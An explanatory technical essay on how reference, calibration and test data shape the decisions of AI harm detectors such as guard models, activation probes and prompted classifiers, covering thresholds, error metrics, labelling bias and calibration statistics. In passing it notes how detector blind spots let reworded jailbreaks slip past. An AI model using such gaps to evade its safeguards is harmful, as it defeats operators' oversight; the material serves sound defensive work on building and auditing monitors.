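# How reference data shape what AI harm detectors catch, and how to choose, audit and update them

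## Where reference data enter a detector

A harm detector is a program that labels a piece of text, usually a request to an AI chatbot or the chatbot's reply, as harmful or harmless under some policy. The policy lists kinds of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or help with weapons. Companies place detectors around their language models (the programs behind chatbots) because training a model to decline harmful requests is not reliable enough. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise decline. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on one such detector, explains that when a detector flags a request before the model has answered, the operator can block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it for review.

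Lists of forbidden words are poor at detecting harm. A question about malware may come from a criminal or from someone who defends a hospital's network, and both may use much the same vocabulary. Builders therefore rely on examples collected beforehand, called reference data, which enter a detector at three places. The scoring reference (R) holds the examples that determine a new input's score. The calibration set (C) holds the examples, usually harmless ones, that the builder uses to choose the threshold, which is the score above which the detector flags an input. The test list (T) holds labelled inputs for measuring the finished detector's errors. Changing T affects what people believe about the detector, and so whether they deploy it, but not the detector's decisions.

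### From score to decision

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the whole procedure in two lines. Let x be a new prompt and s(x; R) its score, with higher scores for more suspicious prompts. The builder picks α, the share of harmless prompts that he or she is prepared to flag by mistake, and scores every prompt in C. Then:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(c; R), for all c in C

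flag x if s(x; R) > τ

Suppose C holds 200 harmless prompts and α is 0.05. The builder sorts the 200 scores from low to high and sets τ to the 190th. At most ten prompts, or 5%, then score above τ. Tehabsim and colleagues use α = 0.05 to compare with earlier work and α = 0.01 as the stricter setting, closer to what a live service can tolerate.

R appears in both lines, but C appears only in the line for τ. Replacing C therefore changes the threshold but not the scores. Replacing R changes the score of x and the scores of all the prompts in C, so the old threshold no longer corresponds to the old α and the builder has to recompute it.

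In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead choose the τ that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary harmless text, so their calibration set must contain attacks as well as harmless prompts.

### The measures

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The nominal rate, α, is the target. The realised rate is measured on harmless inputs that were not used to choose τ, and it can differ greatly from α if those inputs differ from the ones in C.

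The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is one minus the detection rate. The detection rate is best computed separately for each harm category (such as fraud or self-harm) and each attack family (a group of prompts that use the same jailbreak technique). A detector that flags everything in nine families and nothing in the tenth has an average detection rate of 90%, but anyone who learns the tenth technique can get past it every time.

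Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is in the traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for its smaller model over seven public test sets. If those rates held on 100,000 requests of which 100 were harmful, the detector would flag about 90 harmful requests and about 4,300 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in fifty would be correct. The false-positive rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower, because the test sets contain many borderline prompts. F1, the figure most detector papers put first, is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it also depends on how common harm is. The same model averages an F1 of 90.9 on the seven test sets, where harmful prompts are common.

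AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so C doesn't affect it, and it can be high even when the detector is useless at the threshold in use. For example, if every prompt in an attack family scores above 94% of harmless prompts and below the remaining 6%, the AUROC for that family is 0.94. But with α at 0.05, the threshold lies just above the whole family, so the detection rate is zero. AUPRC summarises precision over all detection rates, also without a fixed threshold.

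Nobody knows the true label of every request in live traffic, so operators often report the flag rate, the share of all traffic flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's detectors, reports thresholds calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The paper's final system, a later design, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At most 0.05% of traffic was therefore flagged by mistake, and presumably less, because some flags would have been correct. The flag rate does not show how many harmful requests the system missed.

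### What the scoring reference is in each kind of detector

In a guard model, a language model that only labels text, R is the training set. The common design comes from Llama Guard, which takes a list of harm categories together with the text and returns "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories violated. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guard models at one to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, give the size of Llama Guard's training set as about 10,000 prompts and responses, and *TRACE* (2026) gives 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, a later guard model from Alibaba. Because a guard model answers in words, Xie and colleagues use the probability it assigns to the answer "unsafe" as its score. Training adjusts the parameters slightly in response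 to the examples, and afterwards nobody can look up which example raised a given score.

R includes labels as well as texts. GLiGuard, a recent guard model, learned from a dataset in which people had marked prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. For finer labels, its builders had GPT-4.1 assign each unsafe item to one of 14 harm categories and each unsafe prompt to one of 11 jailbreak strategies (*GLiGuard*, 2026). The detector therefore learned from GPT-4.1's mistakes too. Cunningham and colleagues generate even the training texts from a "constitution", a written statement of what the policy restricts and permits. HaloGuard's builders used the same method to produce 1,259,451 records. A harm that the constitution omits is likely to be missing from R as well.

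A probe's R is also a training set. The probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through Gemini, recorded the activations at one layer near the middle of the model, and trained the classifier to separate these requests from harmless prompts. In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. This adds almost no computation, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

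Their division of the data shows R, C and T in a working project. They used short attacks and ordinary harmless text for training, threshold choice and testing, with different prompts in each. They used harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks, and conversations of several turns, for training and testing but not to choose the threshold. Very long prompts, known jailbreaks and machine-generated attacks appeared only in the test. A low error rate on long prompts is therefore evidence that the probe can handle a kind of input absent from R. A low error rate on short attacks is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar inputs, since R contained plenty of short attacks.

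A nearest-neighbour detector stores its reference examples and compares every new input with them, so the reference data are visible. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores the activations of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. For a new input, it finds the k stored examples with the most similar activations, with k between 3 and 11, and the score is the share that are malicious. It repeats this at several layers and averages the scores. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) instead scores an input as its distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example minus its distance to the 50th-nearest malicious one.

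MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics), a more elaborate related method that Tehabsim and colleagues examine at length, stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones. This average rises when malicious prompts rank ahead of those harmless ones. An anomaly-detection algorithm then gives high scores to prompts whose average ranks across the layers depart from the usual pattern for harmless text. Because the score measures how unusual a prompt is relative to the stored examples, an attack that produces an ordinary pattern gets a low score.

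GradSafe, the detector of Xie and colleagues, uses four reference prompts. The safe ones request a cake recipe and a story about pets; the unsafe ones request fake news and, through a jailbreak, a pornographic story. Xie and colleagues pair each prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient, which records how each parameter of the model would have to change to make that reply more likely. They cut the gradient into about 2.5 million slices and keep those where the unsafe prompts' gradients are similar to each other but not to the safe prompts' gradients. The detector stores the average unsafe gradient on these slices. To score a new prompt, it pairs the prompt with "Sure" and averages the similarity between the new gradient and the stored one across the slices. It flags prompts that score above 0.25, the cut-off Xie and colleagues use on both of their test sets. A fixed cut-off removes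 the need for C but gives no control over α, so the false-positive rate may change on a new kind of traffic.

In a prompted classifier, R is a document containing a written policy. The builder gives a general language model this document and the text to judge, and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the older method, in which a classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples without being given its text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that the document include instructions, definitions, criteria and four to six short labelled examples from both sides of the boundary and close to it, and suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length. Editing the document changes R within minutes, without retraining. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better,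 and the model needs more time and computing power per verdict. Prompted classifiers also often have no threshold to adjust. The one that Kramár and colleagues use as a comparison returns a yes or a no, so a builder who wants fewer false alarms has to reword the prompt or switch models.

Operators also combine these types. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues test, a probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones, which score between a lower and an upper threshold, to a prompted classifier. Such a system has two scoring references, and a miss may come from either. A perplexity filter, by contrast, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It has no collection of harmful examples, so its R is in effect empty, but it still needs C to set the threshold for flagging.

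### Two meanings of "refusal check"

Engineers use this phrase for both a runtime test and an evaluation. In the runtime test, a guard model or probe labels a request, and the label determines whether the system refuses. R and C govern the outcome. In the evaluation, someone sends a fixed list of prompts to a model and counts how often it refuses. XSTest, a widely used list of this kind, has 250 safe prompts of ten types, worded to look risky, and 200 unsafe ones. A good model answers the safe prompts and declines the unsafe ones. Xie and colleagues also ran XSTest through their detector, so a reported XSTest score means little unless the reader knows whether it measures a model's refusals or a detector's flags.

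The evaluation often contains a detector. To count refusals over thousands of replies, evaluators use a program that labels each reply as compliance or refusal, which is one of the tasks GLiGuard learned from human labels. If that program mistakes a cautious answer for a refusal, the model under test scores worse than it should because of an error in the labelling program's scoring reference.

### A case worked by hand

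For example, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 3 might place every prompt on a line from 0 to 100, with similar prompts close together. R holds ten examples. The five harmless ones are at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the one at 50 asks how to report a scam text. The five harmful ones are requests for messages that impersonate a bank, at 56 and 62, and requests for malware, at 90, 95 and 100. C holds ten harmless prompts, at 8, 12, 18, 22, 27, 33, 38, 44, 47 and 53. The builder accepts one false alarm in ten, so α = 0.1 and τ is the ninth-lowest of the ten calibration scores.

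A new prompt at 58 asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to obtain a passcode. Its three nearest neighbours are the fraud examples at 56 and 62 and the harmless example at 50, so it scores 2/3. Among the ten calibration prompts, the seven from 8 to 38 have only harmless neighbours and score 0. Those at 44 and 47 have one harmful neighbour each and score 1/3, and the one at 53 has two and scores 2/3. The detector flags the new prompt because its score exceeds the ninth-lowest calibration score, which is 1/3.

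If two more malware examples, at 92 and 98, replace the two fraud examples, R still has five harmful and five harmless entries. But the new prompt's nearest neighbours are then the harmless examples at 50, 40 and 30, so its score is 0. Every calibration prompt also scores 0, so τ is 0 and the detector lets the new prompt through.

Suppose we restore the fraud examples and change only one prompt in C, replacing the one at 8 with a harmless question at 54 from a bank customer asking whether a text is genuine. This question's neighbours lie at 56, 50 and 62, so it scores 2/3, and the ninth calibration score is now 2/3 as well. The new prompt still scores 2/3, as it did at the start, but this no longer exceeds τ, so the request again goes through.

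| Version | Score of new prompt | Calibration scores | τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original R and C | 2/3 | seven 0, two 1/3, one 2/3 | 1/3 | flagged |
| Two examples in R replaced | 0 | ten 0 | 0 | passed |
| R restored, one prompt in C replaced | 2/3 | six 0, two 1/3, two 2/3 | 2/3 | passed |

The last result depends on how the detector treats a score equal to its threshold. Such ties are frequent when a score can take only four values. Azov and colleagues flag inputs at or above their threshold. Under that convention, the detector in the bottom row would flag the new prompt, but it would also flag two of the ten calibration prompts, twice the false-alarm budget.

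AUROC differs between the two misses. We can calculate it with the new prompt as the only harmful test input and the original ten calibration prompts as the harmless ones, although a real test would need many more harmful prompts and a separate set of harmless ones. With the original R, the new prompt outscores nine of the ten and ties with one, for an AUROC of 0.95. Without the fraud examples, it ties with all ten and AUROC falls to 0.5, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every harmless prompt. The change to C leaves AUROC at 0.95, so lowering the threshold can recover the detection, but with more false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues found both kinds of miss in working detectors.

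## Choosing the harmful examples

The harmful examples in the scoring reference largely determine which harms a detector catches. If every scam prompt a company collects asks for a message impersonating a bank, its detector may miss a request for a message from a supposedly stranded relative. This is selection bias, where the collection lacks some of the cases that occur. Taxonomy bias arises when the policy's list of harm categories, its taxonomy, has no entry for fraud, so nobody looks for scam prompts. Label bias arises when the people who judge the prompts consistently err in one direction, for example by marking a victim's question about a scam as harmful. The builder can address selection bias by collecting more varied examples, taxonomy bias by changing the policy, and label bias by relabeling existing texts.

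### Where the examples come from

Researchers write lists of harmful prompts mostly to test whether a chatbot refuses them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a large test of guard models, observes that AdvBench, HarmBench and similar lists consist mainly of plain instructions whose harmful purpose is obvious. A detector trained on them gets few examples of requests that hide their purpose. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which describes a guard model for the games platform Roblox, adds that many public test sets concentrate on well-known harms such as hate speech, and that they neglect deceptive content, leaks of personal information and requests for donations.

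Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, can supply and label far more examples, but the results depend on who signs up. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work marketplace. Few crowd workers are likely to know what a realistic request for help with money laundering looks like.

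Public datasets also borrow from each other. BeaverTails, which sorts prompts and answers into 14 harm categories, took its prompts from HH-RLHF, an earlier collection from Anthropic. Nandwana and colleagues then took 99,481 training examples from BeaverTails. A kind of request missing from HH-RLHF is probably missing from all of these examples too, so a builder who combines several public datasets may get less variety than expected.

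Language models can write any number of examples of any harm a builder describes. Kang and colleagues used models with little or no safety training for this. But *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that generated prompts tend to be grammatically uniform, too explicit and longer than requested, so a classifier may learn to recognise machine-written prose instead of harm. HaloGuard's builders therefore gave the generator a real prompt to imitate each time and had it write a harmful and a harmless prompt in the same style, so that the classifier could not use style to tell them apart.

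Red-teamers attack a model to find inputs that get past its safeguards. They discover techniques that no list contains, but they are limited to attacks that they think of and that work on the model they are testing. Roblox's red team produced the company's test set, RobloxGuard-Eval, which has 2,872 pairs of prompts and responses, 892 of them violations. Of those violations, 124 involve illegal goods and activities and one involves intellectual property. Seven categories together have only 25 examples, and three of the policy's 25 categories have none. A scoring reference collected in the same way would have similar gaps.

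Flagged user traffic has the vocabulary, spelling and topics of the service it comes from. However, it contains only the harm that an existing detector or a user noticed, and it may not suit another service. For example, the roughly 10,000 prompts in ToxicChat, which people typed into public chatbot demonstrations, may be a poor guide to what a bank's customers ask. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that collected data are labelled under their source's policy, which may differ from the new operator's.

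### Who labels the examples

Much of the evidence on biased reference data comes from detectors of abusive social media posts, which predate today's chatbots. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2018 study by Dixon and colleagues. They showed that detectors could wrongly treat words for identity groups as signs of toxicity when those words appeared disproportionately often in abusive training examples. Correct labels would not have prevented this, because the problem was which comments the builders had collected.

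A year later, Sap and colleagues found that in widely used datasets, text with features of African American English was more likely to be labeled toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators, the people who assign labels, which dialect a tweet was probably in, they marked significantly fewer of these tweets as offensive. Since the tweets were the same, part of the bias in the labels must have come from the annotators.

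Switching datasets would not have helped much. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same racial bias in all five. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites earlier work in which the false-positive rate on African American English reached 46%.

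Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that they were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so the same annotators can cause both misses and false alarms. Hiring experts is not enough to fix this, since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports similar biases among experts and crowd workers.

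Recent guard models have related problems. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed, meaning used to express pride or belonging. None of the eight systems agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. One of them, Llama Guard 3, has a policy that defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, so reclaimed slurs should pass under that policy.

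Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This could affect only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their explanations more than their decisions. Better definitions are therefore a weak remedy, and a builder probably also needs examples labelled by people who know the usage. The test was somewhat unfair to two of the moderation systems. WildGuard's developers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts, and Chance and Chang counted any flag from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", whatever the reason.

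The underlying language models' training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training corpora. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a comparable weakness in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately, on average, for texts in African American Language.

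Guard models may also rely on vocabulary more than their builders intend. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models with a blocklist that removes any text containing a listed sexual term. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each reach about 0.50 with the blocklist and 0.60 with each other, so they agree with a crude word list almost as much as with each other. Llama Guard reaches only 0.25 with the list. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because text with sexual vocabulary often violates a guard's policy. But such blocklists also remove harmless writing by sex educators and gay people, and a guard that relies on the same words would block it too.

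Annotators may also have judged something other than whether each text was harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined two public datasets in which people had chosen between two answers to a prompt. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotators chose the safer answer, but 82.2% of the chosen answers were still unsafe. In HH-RLHF, they rejected the less helpful answer, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. A builder who used the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as harmful examples would fill the scoring reference mostly with harmless text. Kumar and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs.

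These percentages come from GPT-4o-mini, which is itself biased. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 other answers, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it labeled an unsafe answer safe. Nandwana and colleagues had language models label their generated training data and used GPT-4o as the standard for comparison. Measured against human experts' labels, GPT-4o caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless items. A detector trained on such labels can learn these errors as if they were part of the policy.

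### How the mix of categories changes the detection rate

A single overall detection rate depends on the test's mix of harms as well as on the detector. Let w be a category's share of all harmful inputs and d the detector's detection rate in that category. Then:

overall detection rate = sum over all categories of w × d

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hate speech, 90% of malware requests and 40% of fraud. On a test list with 60% hate speech, 30% malware and 10% fraud, it catches 88% of the examples overall (0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%). If a payment service's harmful traffic is 20% hate speech, 30% malware and 50% fraud, the same detector catches 66% of it (0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%). The overall rate is 22 points lower because fraud replaces hate speech in 40% of the mix, and the detector's catch rate for fraud is 55 points lower.

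The formula lets a buyer estimate a detector's performance on their own traffic if the developer publishes a detection rate for each category. The estimate assumes that the cases within each category resemble those in the developer's test. If the test's fraud prompts all impersonate banks but the buyer's users more often face romance scams, the 40% may be wrong for that buyer.

### How uneven detection is in practice

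Published tests often report F1 for each category instead of a detection rate. F1 is high only if precision and detection rate are both high. A guard with a precision of 0.70 and a detection rate of 0.48 has an F1 of 0.57. F1 cannot replace d in the formula for the overall detection rate, because the same F1 can result from many misses or from many false alarms, but it can still be used to identify weak categories.

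Kang and colleagues built POLY-GUARD by extracting over 400 harm categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, such as finance, law and social media. Language models then wrote examples that break each rule and harmless ones on the same topic, over 100,000 items in all. The 19 guards tested had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation under Instagram's rules. Across social media, average precision was 0.701 and the average detection rate was 0.479, so missed harm was a larger problem than false alarms.

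Newer guards do not reliably close the gaps. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech fell slightly, from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more harms but may detect common ones less well. In their tests outside social media, F1 fell sharply between the second and fourth versions, from 0.478 to 0.053 on rules drawn from the EU AI Act and from 0.644 to 0.060 on rules drawn from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A builder who replaced the second version with the fourth because of the Instagram results would have lost nearly all detection in these two areas.

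RobloxGuard-Eval has a finer taxonomy than most, and several established guards do very badly on it. The F1 scores below come from Nandwana and colleagues.

| Guard model | HarmBench | RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.2% | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 78.6% | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 85.7% | 79.6% |

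The six models score close together on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful behaviours. Much of the difference between them on RobloxGuard-Eval probably comes from policy. About a third of the violations in that test set concern political figures, profanity, sensitive real-world events or attempts to lead users off the platform, and many services for adults permit all of these. A guard with a low score may therefore still be good at the task its developers trained it for, but an operator with Roblox's policy could not use it as it stands.

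Most of Roblox Guard's lead comes from its training data. When Nandwana and colleagues trained the same model with the same settings on public datasets only, its F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Language models had generated the missing examples from Roblox's policy. Roblox also wrote the test from that policy, so the 79.6% measures how well the model applies Roblox's rules, not how well it detects harm in general. The overall score is also nearly useless for judging the seven smallest categories, given their 25 examples.

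*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 200 items from each of seven older datasets. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general language models, but several missed more harm outside the categories their documentation lists. Reading that documentation is therefore a quick first test of whether a guard suits a policy.

### How finely to divide the policy

If language models generate the examples, the taxonomy also serves as the list of what to generate. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that how finely the taxonomy divides each harm limits how complete such data can be. A model asked for "requests about fraud" tends to return a few stock cases, but it has to cover more ground if asked separately for fake invoices, romance scams and forged references. HaloGuard's builders divided their policy into 2,940 subcategories, while earlier open guards used roughly 9 to 14 categories.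 They then varied each subcategory by form, such as a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical question.

Narrow subcategories also make it easier to write harmless examples close to the boundary. Arson, for example, has an obvious harmless counterpart in fire investigation, which uses the same words, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", whereas the broader category "violence" has no obvious counterpart. The builders acknowledge that some subcategories end up with few examples, that neighbouring ones may have inconsistent boundaries, and that labels become noisier.

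The argument is plausible, and Roblox Guard's lower score without policy-based examples supports part of it. HaloGuard's high benchmark scores are weaker support, because the model differs from its rivals in other ways, including its paired harmless examples and its 46 languages. Although a coarse taxonomy limits coverage, a fine one does not guarantee it, because dividing fraud into a hundred categories does not help a detector catch a harm that the policy's writers never considered.

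In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) object to rigid taxonomies for this reason. They asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, for bias, sexual content and violence. The annotators also left 5,372 free-form comments, many of which described harms that the form did not cover. People found distorted faces frightening, worried about a child hanging from a railing and mistook red paint for blood. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, often about images they had not rated as harmful.

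The study shows that annotators notice things a fixed form cannot record, although its evidence is about images and a third of the annotators left no comments. Some complaints were about poor image quality, so not every disturbing image should count as a violation. A builder can keep a fine-grained taxonomy for generating examples and still give annotators a "harmful, but no category fits" label with space for a reason. If several annotators give the same reason, the policy may need a new category.

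### Two checks before use

Before training, the builder can compare the reference data with a sample of the traffic the detector will judge. The simplest comparison is a table showing the share of examples in each harm category. Kumar and colleagues made one for a related purpose, training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort their training prompts and the prompts from three public test lists by category. The last column below gives the share of test prompts that still received a harmful response after standard training.

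| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% |
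| All other categories | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% |

Categories that were rare in training made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts, and the models failed on them nearly twice as often. Weighting the last two rows by their test shares gives an overall failure rate of 21.6%. Weighting them by their training shares gives 18.4%, so the training mix alone would have made the models look about three points safer. But rarity doesn't always lead to failure. Child sexual abuse had the smallest share of the training prompts, and the models gave no harmful responses in that category. A builder can use the table to decide where to test first, and the test results to decide where to add examples.

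The other check is a classifier two-sample test, which can reveal differences that the categories miss, such as length or style. The builder takes equal numbers of prompts from the reference and from traffic and converts each into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder, a model that gives similar texts similar numbers. The builder then trains a simple classifier to predict which set a prompt came from and measures its AUROC on prompts held back from training. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance. Harmful reference prompts should be compared with harmful traffic, and harmless prompts with harmless traffic. Otherwise the classifier may succeed merely because most traffic is harmless.

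Kumar and colleagues ran this test on the same training data. The classifier separated it from the three test lists with an AUROC of 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.998 for AdvBench. When they split the training data into two halves and tried to tell those apart, the AUROC was 0.503. A second encoder produced similar results. Every builder should run this split-half comparison, because it shows what AUROC to expect when there is no real difference.

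A high AUROC may reflect only a superficial difference, such as test lists consisting of short commands while users write longer questions. The builder should therefore read the prompts that the classifier classified most confidently and judge whether they contain harms or phrasings that the reference lacks.

A low AUROC can also hide a new kind of harm. Suppose 2% of harmful traffic is a new kind of fraud that the classifier separates perfectly from the reference, and the other 98% is indistinguishable from the reference. AUROC is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, well within the random variation that Kumar and colleagues saw between their two halves. The category table would show the new fraud only if that fraud had its own row.

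## Setting the threshold

A scoring reference produces only scores, so the builder still has to set the threshold τ. Most builders use the quantile rule introduced earlier, which limits false alarms by leaving a chosen share α of the harmless calibration scores above τ. A builder can also limit misses by setting τ at the lowest score among a set of harmful examples, so that the detector catches all of them. Both limits hold only for inputs that resemble the examples used.

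### Two rules and their guarantees

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call the lowest score among known harmful examples the "pessimistic" threshold. They trained three toxic-text classifiers built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, then chose thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate speech detection. For comparison, they computed a balanced threshold, which maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The false-alarm figures in the table are calculated from the precision they report.

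| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Harmful caught / false alarms | Pessimistic threshold | Harmful caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 / 6 | 0.13 | 100 / 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 / 25 | 0.15 | 100 / 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 / 3 | 0.80 | 100 / 3 |

The pessimistic threshold detects all 100 harmful records that define it, but with the two weaker classifiers it also flags more than half of the harmless records. It can miss other harmful records, even from the same dataset. When Kezins and colleagues scored 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records, each classifier gave at least one a score below its pessimistic threshold. The Llama classifier, with a threshold of 0.80, gave one a score of 0.003.

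The rule does support a weaker claim. If a new harmful input comes from the same source as the first 100, the chance of missing it is about 1%, because each of the 101 inputs is equally likely to have the lowest score. But attackers deliberately break this condition by rewording a request until it passes. The rule is also fragile because a single record sets the threshold, so one harmless text mislabeled as harmful could pull τ close to zero.

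The quantile rule limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. Its advantage is that past harmless prompts are a better guide to future ones than past attacks are to future attacks, because ordinary users have little reason to change how their prompts score. A builder with labelled harmful examples should compute both the quantile and pessimistic thresholds. If the pessimistic threshold is higher, any τ between the two catches all the known harmful examples and stays within the false-alarm limit. If it is lower, as it would be for the BERT classifier at α = 0.05, the builder has to accept more false alarms or some misses, or improve the scores.

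### Exchangeability and sampling error

The quantile rule's guarantee depends on exchangeability. The 200 calibration prompts and the next harmless prompt from a user are exchangeable if, after shuffling them together, nobody could do better than chance at picking out the new one. Calibration prompts drawn at random from the same service in the same week roughly meet this condition, but prompts from a published dataset usually do not. The two-sample test described earlier, run with harmless prompts in both samples, will often detect the difference.

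If the condition holds, the new prompt is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking by score (ignoring ties). With α = 0.01, τ is the 198th of the 200 calibration scores, so two calibration prompts score above it. The new prompt exceeds τ if it takes one of the top three places, which has a 3/201 chance, or 1.5%. To bring the chance down to the target, statisticians set τ to the calibration score in place m = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration prompts. Here m is 199, and the chance falls to 2/201, or 1.0%.

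However, this 1.0% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the standard guarantee controls only that average, not how often a single calibration set turns out badly. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the full distribution of the share of harmless inputs below the threshold, which is Beta(m, n − m + 1). With 200 prompts and a 1% target, the realised false-positive rate therefore follows Beta(2, 199) and lies between 0.1% and 2.8% for 95% of calibration sets. Without the correction, the range is 0.3% to 3.6%. Two builders who follow the same procedure on the same traffic could therefore get very different numbers of false alarms.

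| Calibration prompts | Realised rate, 1% target | Realised rate, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. Its example allows an error rate of 10%, and the realised rate then typically falls between 8% and 12%. A 1% target needs more data for the same relative precision. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the realised rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target rate and n is the number of calibration prompts. For small α, the typical gap between the realised rate and the target, as a fraction of the target, is therefore about 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration prompts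 expected above τ. This gap is about 70% of the target when nα is 2 and about 10% when nα is 100.

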